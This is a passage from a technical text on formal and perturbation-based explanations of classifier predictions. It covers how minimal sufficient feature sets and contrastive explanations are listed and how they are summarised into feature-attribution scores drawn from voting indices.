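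Contrastive explanations can be listed this way because the solver only has to determine at each step whether a suitable input exists. To find a new sufficient set, it would have to determine whether there is a new set of features such that all inputs with those values get the same class. This question combines "there exists" with "for all", so a solver that looks for a single input cannot answer it in one call. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no direct way to list sufficient sets and concluded that they have to be found through the contrastive explanations.

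They also point out that the number of calls needed to find one contrastive explanation can grow with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas every known method for finding a minimal sufficient set may need a number of calls proportional to the number of features.

Direct listing can take far fewer rounds than the loop. The earlier rule has 20 features in ten pairs and gives class 1 if every pair has at least one feature on. It has 10 contrastive explanations and 1,024 minimal sufficient sets. The loop cannot stop until both lists are complete, so it needs 1,034 rounds even if we want only the contrastive explanations. Direct listing finds the ten and then needs one last proof that there are no more. That proof has to cover all 1,024 ways of keeping one feature in each pair, so some of the work moves into the solver, which may or may not be able to avoid checking them one by one.

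Direct listing is awkward for neural networks because most verifiers accept only a range of values for each feature, and a condition such as "at least one of these features keeps its value" can't be written that way. In the loop, the separate solver handles all such conditions, and the verifier receives only the lists of free and fixed features.

A solver that accepts general conditions can also return the smallest contrastive explanations first. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for boosted trees that tell handwritten threes from fives, treating each of the 784 pixels as a feature with 16 possible values. They stopped at 2,000 explanations per image. For one picture of a five, each explanation had between one and six pixels. Stopping early is less of a problem in this order, because the list already includes every explanation up to the last size the program finished.

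### Complete lists for boosted trees

The largest set of complete lists comes from the tabular experiment in the same 2020 work. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, not neural networks, with 50 trees per class and three levels per tree. They translated the trees into logical formulas and ran the loop on every prediction in six datasets until no candidate was left. The figures below, from Ignatiev and colleagues, are averages per prediction, except for the longest time:

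| Dataset | Predictions | Minimal sufficient sets | Their size | Contrastive explanations | Their size | Solver calls | Time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 16 | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 27 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Spambase (e-mail) | 2,344 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 75 | 2.9 s | 23.1 s |
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 88 | 1.4 s | 13.1 s |
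| Recidivism | 3,696 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 157 | 1.0 s | 8.9 s |
| German credit | 1,000 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 748 | 16.9 s | 193.0 s |

The program finished all 17,811 predictions in about ten hours of computing time. It needed roughly four to six solver calls for each set it found, so the number of calls varied mostly with the length of the list. The hardest German credit prediction took 7,829 calls.

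On the lending data, a prediction often has only one or two minimal sufficient sets, so a single list of scores may not leave out much. On the German credit data, a prediction has 59 such sets on average, and one list of scores represents them all. None of the datasets had many features, however. For the e-mails, Ignatiev and colleagues kept only ten words per message because more would have taken too long.

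The approach also works for other simple models. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) list all the minimal explanations for a finite automaton, a machine that reads a word character by character and accepts or rejects it. The features are the positions in the word. One automaton rejects "accc", and fixing positions 1 and 2 is enough to guarantee the rejection, as is fixing positions 1 and 4. We can make the automaton accept by changing position 1 ("bccc") or positions 2 and 4 ("abcd"). As in the one-neuron network, two features, here positions 2 and 4, can replace each other. Checking a candidate is quick for an automaton, so the main obstacle is the number of sets. With neural networks, each check can be slow as well.

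### Partial lists for neural networks

Two studies from 2024 extended the loop to neural networks by using a robustness verifier to check each candidate. Both consider only inputs within a set distance of the original, and Izza and colleagues point out that MARCO still works under this limit once we replace the solver. But they measured only the time to find one minimal sufficient set per image. This took an average of about 85 minutes on a convolutional digit network, even with 60 processor cores, so finding a hundred sets would take about six days at that rate.

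Izza and Marques-Silva listed contrastive explanations but stopped at 100 per image. This took an average of 253 seconds on a small convolutional network for traffic signs and 7,133 seconds on a fully connected digit network. That is about 2.5 and 71 seconds per explanation, compared with 18 and 588 seconds for an isolated search on the same networks. One likely reason is that the loop starts from a candidate in which many features are already fixed, so there is less to shrink.

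Because the lists were capped at 100 explanations, their full lengths are unknown. For one traffic sign, the 100 explanations had 59 pixels on average but together used only 160 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so each of those 160 appeared in about 37 explanations on average. Izza and Marques-Silva observe that the explanations often share features, which makes the important pixels easy to see. But the overlap may come partly from the search, because consecutive candidates can differ by a single pixel and the first 100 explanations may all come from one small part of a much longer list.

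Subsets have been listed for larger networks only by using a different kind of feature and no verifier. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) replace pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". Each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations. To remove a concept from an image, they remove the activations' component in that direction and then run the rest of the network. They use vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and widely used image classifiers, including ResNet18 and VGG19.

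Canizales and colleagues test whether a set of concepts is sufficient by erasing all the other concepts at once and checking whether the prediction stays the same. This is much weaker than a proof, because passing the test shows that the set is sufficient only if bringing back an erased concept never overturns the prediction. They assume that it never does and report experiments that support the assumption. The test for the beer review had the same weakness.

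They compared three ways of listing the sets. The first is the loop from 2020, with at most 250 rounds per image. The second takes all the sets that the loop found for a group of similar images and tries each of them on every other image in the group. The third simply tests all single concepts and pairs. Each run could take up to ten hours. The table gives the average numbers of sufficient sets and contrastive explanations per image, for one of their three methods of erasing concepts:

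| Network and images | Loop | Loop, then sharing between images | All sets of one or two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars it recognised | 42.5 and 8.0 | 547.7 and 1,601.7 | 216.2 and 3.5 |
| ResNet18, trucks it misclassified | 28.6 and 7.1 | 87.7 and 45.8 | 614.4 and 400.9 |
| VGG19, cats it recognised | 62.6 and 7.1 | 713.6 and 336.8 | 167.0 and 48.1 |
| VGG19, satellite images of lakes it took for pasture | 194.9 and 51.6 | 10,233.8 and 665.0 | 3.8 and 464.7 |

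The loop's lists are far from complete. For the trucks, it found about 29 sufficient sets per image, while testing single concepts and pairs found 614. For the lakes, the two numbers add up to nearly 250, so the cap on rounds must have stopped most of the runs. Sharing then raised the number of sufficient sets to more than 10,000 per image.

Canizales and colleagues set the loop to search for sufficient sets, as in the 2020 version, so it found contrastive explanations first. This order also mattered because with LEACE, a slower method of erasing concepts, the loop found some contrastive explanations but ran out of time before finding a sufficient set.

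None of these three studies produced a complete list for a neural network that is backed by proofs.

### When both lists are long

Faster verifiers would help, but they would not shorten the lists. Consider a single neuron that outputs class 1 when at least 10 of its 20 binary inputs are on, and suppose that all 20 are on. Any ten features guarantee the prediction, and nine do not. To change it, we have to switch off eleven. The numbers of sets are therefore

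minimal sufficient sets: 20! / (10! · 10!) = 184,756

contrastive explanations: 20! / (11! · 9!) = 167,960.

In the example with ten pairs, one of the two lists had only ten entries, and we could read everything from it. Here both lists are long. The loop needs 352,716 rounds, and direct listing still has to find 167,960 sets. If each set took 71 seconds to find, as on the digit network, direct listing would run for more than four months.

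This rule is also the worst case for 20 features, since a collection in which no set contains another can have at most 184,756 members. For 784 pixels, the maximum has 235 digits. Real networks may stay far below the maximum, but even a network with one neuron can reach it, as this example shows.

The way we choose candidates affects which explanations we have if we stop early. Suppose the loop always proposes a smallest hitting set. A candidate with ten features fails, and the only sufficient set that rules it out consists of the other ten. The loop therefore has to find all 184,756 sufficient sets before it can propose a candidate with eleven features and find its first contrastive explanation. The version by Izza and Marques-Silva can avoid this because it accepts larger candidates. It could free all 20 features in the first round and immediately shrink that set to a contrastive explanation.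 The total number of rounds stays the same.

A long list of subsets can have a short summary. "Any ten features will do" describes all 184,756 sufficient sets of this neuron, but the loop can only produce them one by one, and someone who has seen the first hundred can only guess that the pattern continues.

### Grouping features

The usual way to reduce the number of rounds is to treat several features as one. If we divide the 20 inputs into five groups of four and fix or free each group as a whole, fixing any three groups guarantees the prediction, and freeing any three can change it. There are then ten minimal sufficient sets and ten contrastive explanations, so listing them all takes 20 rounds instead of 352,716. The duality still holds for the groups because its proof doesn't depend on what counts as a feature.

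Using groups of features makes the subsets less precise. Three groups contain twelve features, although ten would be enough. With images, the excess can be much larger, as in Bassan and Katz's digit experiment. We can then remove unneeded pixels from a set of groups one at a time, but this finds only one of the possibly many minimal sets inside it.

Grouping can also hide alternatives. If we group features 2 and 3 of the one-neuron network, the only minimal sufficient set consists of feature 1 and the group, so the group looks necessary. If we instead group feature 2 with feature 4, which the network ignores, we still get two minimal sufficient sets, but one of them now includes feature 4. Neighbouring pixels often carry similar information, so grouping them is likely to hide alternatives, as grouping features 2 and 3 does.

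Moderate grouping may not shorten the lists enough either. Dividing a 28 × 28 image into squares of 4 × 4 pixels gives 49 groups, which still allows up to about 63 trillion minimal sufficient sets. Squares of 7 × 7 pixels give 16 groups and at most 12,870 sets, which is manageable, but each square then covers a sixteenth of the image.

Using concepts as the features is another way to reduce their number, and concepts have names that people understand. But a concept is harder to isolate than a square of pixels, and Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one concept can also change the strength of others. The results also depend on how concepts are erased. With the three methods they used, the loop found an average of 8.0, 16.4 and 3.0 contrastive explanations per image for the cars that ResNet18 recognised.

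They then count how often each set occurs across a group of images, and report that a few short sets cover most of the images. The sets in this summary no longer all belong to one prediction. For example, they list {harbour} as a sufficient set for ships and {bay, countryside} as a contrastive explanation. The two sets share no concept, so if their assumption about restored concepts holds, the duality implies that the sets come from different images.

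## Searching for alternative subsets without proofs

The verifiers described earlier are too slow for most networks used on photographs or text. For these networks, researchers search for subsets by running the network on many altered inputs and looking at the outputs. This search can find sets of features that change the prediction when altered, but it can't prove that a set is minimal, that it withstands every permitted change, or that no other set exists.

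### What is present and what is missing

The Contrastive Explanations Method uses the network's gradients to find an altered input. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bases the method on medical diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. Doctors call the cough, cold and fever pertinent positives because they support the diagnosis, and the missing sputum and chills pertinent negatives because their absence rules out pneumonia. In an image of a handwritten digit, a black pixel counts as missing.

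The method needs the input x₀ and the network's scores and slopes. To find a pertinent negative, it looks for a change δ that only adds to the image and makes this sum as small as possible:

c·f(x₀ + δ) + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ·‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂².

f is the original class's score minus the highest rival score, with a floor of −κ, so f stops falling once a rival leads by κ. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical images. It rebuilds unusual images badly, so the last term keeps the altered image realistic. c, β and γ are weights.

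For a pertinent positive, the method looks for a small part of the image that the network still assigns to the original class when everything else is black. In one example, the pertinent positive for a 3 looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5.

If the altered image gets another class, the changed pixels form a prediction-changing set. This set may not be minimal, because the sum can be lower when a change is spread over more pixels. Suppose two pixels affect the scores equally and a total change of 1 is enough. Changing one pixel by 1 and changing both by 0.5 give the same ‖δ‖₁, but the squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The sum is therefore lower when both pixels change, although changing either one by 1 would be enough. The method also returns only one result per run, which can depend on the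 weights and the starting point.

Pertinent negatives exclude changes that remove something from the input. The one-neuron network has no pertinent negative at (1,1,1,1) because all features are already on, even though {1} and {2,3} are contrastive explanations. The pertinent positive is {1,2} or {1,3}. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe pertinent positives as necessary and sufficient, but neither feature 2 nor feature 3 is necessary here, since each can replace the other.

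### Asking for several altered inputs

DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, searches for k altered inputs c₁, …, c_k at the same time. It minimises

(1/k)·Σ loss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k)·Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂·det(K), with Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

The loss is low when an altered input gets the desired class, and the middle term keeps the altered inputs close to the original x. The determinant det(K) measures diversity. It is 0 if two altered inputs are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart. For two inputs at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

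Suppose we ask for two altered inputs for the one-neuron network, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, and measure distance by the number of features that differ. The best pair of class-0 inputs is (0,1,1,1) and (1,0,0,1). These are the witnesses for {1} and {2,3}, so the diversity term leads us to both contrastive explanations. If we ask for three different inputs, the third has to include an unnecessary change, because there is no third contrastive explanation, but we can't tell this from the output.

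The diversity term compares the altered inputs, not the sets of changed features, so two proposals that raise an applicant's savings to 10,000 and to 90,000 count as far apart even though they change the same feature. DiCE also has a clean-up step that moves features back towards their original values while the new prediction holds, but the tests by Ignatiev and colleagues showed that this doesn't remove every unnecessary change.

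Even if we restore every feature we can, the remaining set may not be minimal. For example, the earlier formula gives class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4·x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. With the input (1,1,1), raising both x₂ and x₃ to 2.6 changes the class, and restoring either of them changes it back. Both features look necessary, but raising x₂ alone to 4 would also have changed the class. Restoring features tests only the new values we already have, but a set is minimal only if no permitted values for a smaller subset of it would change the class.

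### Altered prompts for language models

A language model that writes text has no fixed list of classes, so we first have to decide what counts as a different output. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, let the user choose a scoring function g that compares the original response with the new one. They then look for a prompt x that solves

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ,

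where x₀ is the original prompt, f counts the replaced pieces of text and δ is now a threshold. One of their scoring functions uses a separate language model to estimate how likely it is that the new response contradicts the old one. Another estimates which response a user would prefer.

The simpler of the two algorithms splits the prompt into n pieces. It masks each piece in turn, has another model fill the gap, and runs the language model on all n new prompts. If no new prompt's score reaches the threshold, it keeps the replacement with the highest score and tries the other n − 1 pieces. Long documents would need too many runs, so the main algorithm, CELL, sets a fixed limit on them. It starts from several altered prompts, repeatedly keeps the most promising ones, and tries more variations of those.

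In one example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters contradicted its earlier answer when the question said "conservatism" instead of "right-wing conservatism". Luss and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that CELL produced far more contradictions than asking a language model to edit the prompt. However, they counted contradictions with the same kind of model that guides CELL's search, which favours CELL.

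CELL stops at the first prompt that reaches the threshold, so it finds one set of changed pieces and not the alternatives. That set may include pieces that no longer need to change once later pieces have been replaced. A piece that seems unimportant may matter if it is replaced with a different word. If the language model's responses are sampled randomly, some of the difference between the two responses may be due to chance.

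### Disjoint sufficient subsets

Sufficient input subsets approach the problem from the other side. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for small sets of features that keep a model's output above a threshold τ when all other features have a fill-in value, usually their average in the data. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Blank the feature whose loss lowers the output least, then the next, until every feature is blank.
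2. Put the features back in reverse order until the output reaches τ again. The restored features form one subset.
3. Blank this subset for good and repeat with the remaining features, until they can no longer reach τ together.

For the one-neuron network, we can use the sum inside the neuron as the output, 0 as the threshold and 0 as the fill-in value. The algorithm blanks the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 and then puts back 1 and 2, which gives {1,2}. The remaining features, 3 and 4, are not enough on their own, so the search ends. It misses {1,3} because feature 1 is already in {1,2}.

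The subsets can't share features, which keeps the list short but can leave out almost all the alternatives. For example, the earlier rule that requires at least one feature from each of ten pairs has 1,024 minimal sufficient sets. The list can include at most two of them, because each uses half of the 20 features.

Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single feature from a subset takes the output below τ, although dropping several at once might not. They also prove that blanking all the subsets together takes the output below τ. If the fill-in values are permitted and falling below τ counts as a new prediction, the subsets together form a prediction-changing set, which must contain a contrastive explanation. In the example, this set is {1,2}, and it contains the contrastive explanation {1}.

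They applied the method to neural networks for text, DNA and images. In one beer review, they found three separate groups of words that were each enough for a network to predict a good aroma. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network relied on short strokes, while a fully connected network relied on pixels all over the digit. The two networks performed similarly, but the subsets from one were usually not enough for the other. Finding the first subset in a 784-pixel image takes about 308,000 runs of the network, many of which can be done in parallel. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) uses the same criteria for language models on programming tasks.

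### How many image regions are enough

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a network can recognise a photograph from more than one region. The researchers divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that gave at least 90% of the original confidence, meaning the probability that the network assigns to the image's class. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising groups and extends each by one patch at a time. They tested VGGNet, an older convolutional network, on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet.

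For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image, were enough. The search found more than one sufficient region in 18% of the images when the regions could not overlap, and in 31% when they could share one patch, or 2% of the image.

Shitole and colleagues also report averages of 1.87 and 4.51 regions per image, which don't fit these percentages. To reach an average of 1.87, the 3% of images that the percentages leave out would need more than 20 regions each, and the reported variance of 1.01 rules that out. The percentages are probably right. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening later ran the same program on a VGG network and about 3,900 ImageNet images (*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, 2023). Their counts imply that 17% of the images had more than one separate region.

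Their own program, MULTEX, searches without a fixed grid and builds on ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. ReX covers different parts of an image and ranks the pixels by their estimated influence on the class. MULTEX then shows the network only a small circle of the image, and enlarges or moves the circle until the network predicts the original class again. It uses the ranking to trim the region, repeats the search from other places, and keeps as many regions as possible within a chosen limit on overlap.

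In one photograph of a tennis player, MULTEX found that part of the player's shorts was enough for the network to predict "racket", with slightly higher confidence than for two regions that showed the racket itself. Someone who saw only one region might have missed this error.

The table shows the share of ImageNet images with more than one region when no overlap was allowed, calculated from the counts that Chockler and colleagues report:

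| Network | Beam search, 90% of confidence | MULTEX, 90% of confidence | MULTEX, any confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 28% | 13% | 98% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 10% | 5% | 31% |

For ConvNeXt, MULTEX found several regions in about one in eight images with the confidence requirement, and in nearly all images without it. Only one of the two programs found far fewer alternatives for ConvNeXt than for ResNet50, so the counts partly reflect the search method. They also depend on how extensive the search is. When Shitole and colleagues increased the number of groups in their beam search from 3 to 15, the share of images with exactly one region fell from 84% to 79%.

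A search that finds only one region therefore doesn't show that there is only one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, suggest comparing approximate methods with known best solutions on small problems. One could similarly run these programs on a small network whose subsets are all known and count how many they miss.

The vision transformer has the fewest alternatives in every column, but the ban on overlap may explain part of this. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) ran the beam search on 13 networks and counted all minimal regions, including overlapping ones. The transformer Swin-T had 8.9 regions per image, and ResNet50 had 6.8. Swin-T's regions were also larger, at 8.0 patches against 7.3, and fewer large regions fit into an image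 without overlapping. Transformers that had learned from a convolutional network had more regions, and these were smaller, averaging fewer than six patches.

Transformers' confidence also falls more gradually when part of a region is removed. Jiang and colleagues removed patches from the minimal regions and counted the smaller groups that still gave at least half the original confidence. Swin-T had 7,268 such groups per image and ResNet50 had 297. A 90% cut-off records only whether a region reaches it, so a list of minimal regions misses this gradual decline and describes Swin-T less well than ResNet50.

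Seeing several regions can help people predict what a network will do. Shitole and colleagues arranged up to three regions in a structured attention graph, which shows how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed. Sixty students each answered ten questions about which of two partly covered images would get the higher confidence. Those who used the graphs got 8.6 right on average, while those who used ordinary heatmaps got 5.3 or 5.4, barely better than guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that people with no explanation were right 57% of the time, so the heatmaps didn't help.

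The graphs had an advantage in this task because they show the confidence for many partly covered images. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the regions scored significantly lower than those who saw the full graph, so the list of regions was only part of what helped.

### One fill-in value is not every value

Like the blanking test for the beer review, these image programs try only one fill-in value, which takes a single run. In effect, they start from a blank image and look for a minimal set of original pixels that restores the class. Trying only one value lets them work on large networks, but it also means the regions they find may not be sufficient.

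Revealing more of the original image can change a network's prediction. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. ResNet50 recognises a ladybug from a small part of a photograph when the rest is blank. Showing at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the class to a newt, although ResNet50 classifies the whole photograph as a ladybug.

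This breaks the link with contrastive explanations. Suppose that blanking a region Y changes the class of the full image, and that a region S keeps the class no matter which other parts are blank. Then S and Y must overlap, for the same reason that every sufficient set overlaps every contrastive explanation. But if we have tested S only with everything else blank, S and Y may have no pixel in common. Kelly and Chockler prove that they must still overlap if showing more of the image never overturns the class, but the ladybug example shows that real networks don't meet this condition.

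We can still use such regions to look for contrastive explanations. A minimal hitting set of the regions is a candidate, and it is prediction-changing if blanking it changes the class. When a test fails, meaning the class changes when only S is visible, the pixels outside S also form a prediction-changing set. Both conclusions hold as long as we permit blanked images. However, the sets from failed tests are usually large, and we learn little from them about which pixels matter.

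The fill-in value also affects the results. Shitole and colleagues mainly used black. When they used a blurred copy of the image instead, small regions were enough for more of the images, probably because black patches create artificial edges. If the confidence requirement is low, a region can keep the class with far less confidence than the full image gives. In one study, a tiny region of a photograph was enough for "washbasin", but with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. Across the study's two convolutional networks and Swin transformer, the regions ReX found that kept the class covered only about 4% of the image on average. Regions that matched the original confidence, and whose removal also changed the class, covered about 53%.

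### When blanking itself changes the prediction

Networks rarely see half-blank inputs in training, and their predictions on such inputs can be biased towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show this in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* with a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. It correctly predicts "tumour" for one full scan. When they blank parts unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

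To measure this missingness bias, they compare how often each class occurs before and after blanking random features:

bias = Σ q(class) · ln( q(class) / p(class) ),

where p is the share of predictions for a class on full inputs and q is its share on blanked inputs. If a network predicts "tumour" for half of the full scans but only a tenth of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.1·ln(0.2) + 0.9·ln(1.8), or about 0.37. The measure is zero if the shares stay the same, even if many individual predictions change in opposite directions.

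This bias can distort both kinds of search. If blank scans already get "healthy", the empty set passes the test for any healthy scan, and we learn nothing about the features behind the prediction. For a scan with a tumour, a region has to overcome the bias towards "healthy", so it may need more pixels than the tumour itself. Irrelevant patches can also look like a contrastive explanation, because blanking them changes the class. Formally, they qualify as prediction-changing if we permit blanked scans, so we have to decide whether we care about inputs with black squares.

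Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal that needs little computation. It leaves the network unchanged and adds a small linear layer that adjusts the class scores. They train this layer so that its prediction for a blanked input matches the network's prediction for the full input. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is blanked, they recommend a separate correction for each share of blanked features. They tested MCal on medical data with a vision transformer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and boosted trees. It consistently reduced the bias, and often did as well as or better than retraining the model. On brain scans, it also improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP, which also blank features.

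MCal needs the scores for each class, which some commercial language models don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. Even with MCal, testing a region with one fill-in value doesn't show what would happen with other values. MCal also changes the scores, so a region that passes with the corrected model may still get a different class from the original network.

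## How a list of subsets becomes a score for each feature

Few people will read a list of 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, so long lists need a summary. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, proposed giving each feature the share of the prediction's minimal sufficient sets that contain it. They call this share the formal feature attribution (FFA). If A is the complete list of minimal sufficient sets and |A| is its length, then

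FFA(i) = (number of sets in A that contain i) / |A|.

At the input (1,1,1,1), the one-neuron network has the minimal sufficient sets {1,2} and {1,3}. Feature 1 is in both, features 2 and 3 are in one each, and feature 4 is in neither, so their FFA scores are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A feature is necessary exactly when its score is 1 and irrelevant exactly when its score is 0. The scores add up to the average size of a minimal sufficient set, here 2, because each set counts once for every feature in it.

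### Giving small sets more weight

FFA treats a set of two features like a set of ten, although a feature in the smaller set arguably does more of the work. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey therefore also define a weighted version, in which each set S divides one point equally among its features:

weighted FFA(i) = (sum of 1/|S| over the sets S in A that contain i) / |A|.

These scores always add up to 1. For the one-neuron network, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Each is half the feature's FFA because both sets have two features.

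The two versions can rank features differently when the sets differ in size. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, give an example with a hand-written rule model, not a neural network. It accepts a loan application if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the applicant is under 20 and the loan is for education,
- the applicant is over 30, the loan is for real estate and the credit score is above 700,
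- the credit score is above 700 and the bank balance is above 300,000,
- the applicant is over 25 and the bank balance is above 1,000,000.

The model rejects a 22-year-old who wants a real-estate loan and has a credit score of 0 and a balance of 50,000. The minimal sufficient sets for the rejection are {age, credit}, {age, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}. Age, credit and balance are in two sets each, so all three have an FFA of 2/3, and purpose has 1/3. The weighted scores are 1/3 for age, 5/18 for credit and for balance, and 1/9 for purpose. Age comes first in the weighted scores because both of its sets have only two features, while credit and balance are each in one set of two and one set of three.

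The choice may matter little in practice. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with boosted trees, the two versions were almost identical after rescaling.

### Scores from the theory of voting

Game theorists faced a similar problem in measuring the power of parties in a parliament. Their counterpart of a minimal sufficient set is a minimal winning coalition, a group of parties that has a majority but would lose it if any member left. The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal winning coalitions that include a party. The Deegan-Packel index adds up 1/|S| over those coalitions, where |S| is the number of parties in coalition S. FFA and weighted FFA are these two indices divided by |A|.

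Biradar and colleagues, who worked independently of Yu's team, asked which conditions single out each index. Both indices meet these three:

- Symmetry: renumbering the features does not change their scores.
- Null feature: a feature in no minimal sufficient set gets 0.
- Minimal monotonicity: a feature that belongs to the same minimal sufficient sets in two predictions gets the same score in both. If it belongs to further sets in one of them, its score there is at least as high.

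The conditions for the two indices differ only in the required total. The Holler-Packel scores must add up to the sum of the sets' sizes, and the Deegan-Packel scores to the number of sets. For the one-neuron network, these totals are 4 and 2. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only score that meets its four conditions. If a feature is missing from some sets, minimal monotonicity lets us delete those sets without changing its score, so a shorter list determines the score. The features that belong to every set are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry, and the required total then fixes their value.

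Biradar and colleagues show that no score can satisfy the other three conditions and also always total 1, as the Shapley value does here. Suppose {1,2} is the only minimal sufficient set for one prediction. If the scores must total 1, features 1 and 2 get 1/2 each by symmetry. Now suppose another prediction has the sets {1,2} and {3,4}. Features 1 and 2 belong to the same set as before, so they keep their scores of 1/2. The same reasoning gives features 3 and 4 scores of 1/2 each, which brings the total to 2.

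Dividing by |A| can therefore lower a feature's score even when the sets containing it stay the same. In this example, feature 1's FFA falls from 1 to 1/2 and its weighted FFA from 1/2 to 1/4, although it belongs to exactly the same set. The axioms support the raw counts, not the shares. The division doesn't change the ranking of features within one prediction, but a difference in FFA between two predictions may only mean that the one with the lower FFA has more alternatives.

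Biradar and colleagues also study the responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the feature. It depends only on that set, so it has its own axioms. For example, merging several relevant features into one must not produce a score higher than the sum of their separate scores. They do not argue that any of the three indices is better than the others.

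Other scores use all the sufficient sets, including those that would still be sufficient with a feature removed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* describes Shapley values for a game in which a set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) also adapts the Banzhaf, Johnston and Andjiga voting indices to score features.

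### What the summary leaves out

When we lowered the one-neuron network's threshold from 2.5 to 1.5, the minimal sufficient sets changed from {1,2} and {1,3} to {1} and {2,3}, but the Shapley values stayed the same. Some of the new scores register the change and others do not:

| Score for features 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
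| Weighted FFA | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
| Holler-Packel | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Shapley values over sufficient sets | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 |

FFA correctly shows that feature 1 is necessary only at the higher threshold. But at the lower threshold, it gives features 1, 2 and 3 the same score, although feature 1 is sufficient alone and features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together. Weighted FFA gives feature 1 the highest score at both thresholds, but does not show whether it is necessary.

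FFA can also be identical for very different rules. For example, when four binary features are all on, the rule "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" has two minimal sufficient sets, {1,2} and {3,4}, and each feature is in one of them. The rule "at least two of the four" has six, one for every pair, and each feature is in three. Every feature has an FFA of 1/2 and a weighted FFA of 1/4 under both rules. But features 1 and 3 together guarantee the prediction only under the second rule. To change the prediction, we have to switch off one feature from each of its two sets under the first rule, and any three features under the second.

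The raw counts do separate these two rules, since each feature's Holler-Packel index is 1 under the first and 3 under the second. But they don't separate rules that have the same number of sets and pair the features differently. If the minimal sufficient sets are {1,3} and {2,4} instead of {1,2} and {3,4}, every score in the table stays the same. The scores show how often each feature appears but not which features belong together, which is what we listed the sets to find out.

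### Why a complete list of contrastive explanations is not enough

The complete list of contrastive explanations shows at a glance which features have an FFA of 0 or 1. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) proved in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that it is hard to compute the values in between from this list without writing out the minimal sufficient sets, even if every contrastive explanation has only two features.

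When every contrastive explanation contains two features, we can draw the features as points and the explanations as lines between them, as with the pairs of pixels in Bassan and Katz's lower bound. For example, the rejected loan application has the contrastive explanations {age, purpose}, {age, credit}, {age, balance} and {credit, balance}, so its drawing has four points and four lines. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal vertex covers, which include at least one end of every line and no unnecessary points. A feature's FFA is the share of these covers that contain it.

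Every drawing of this kind can come from a neural network. A network with one hidden neuron per line can output class 1 exactly when at least one end of every line is on. If all features are on, its contrastive explanations are the pairs of features joined by a line.

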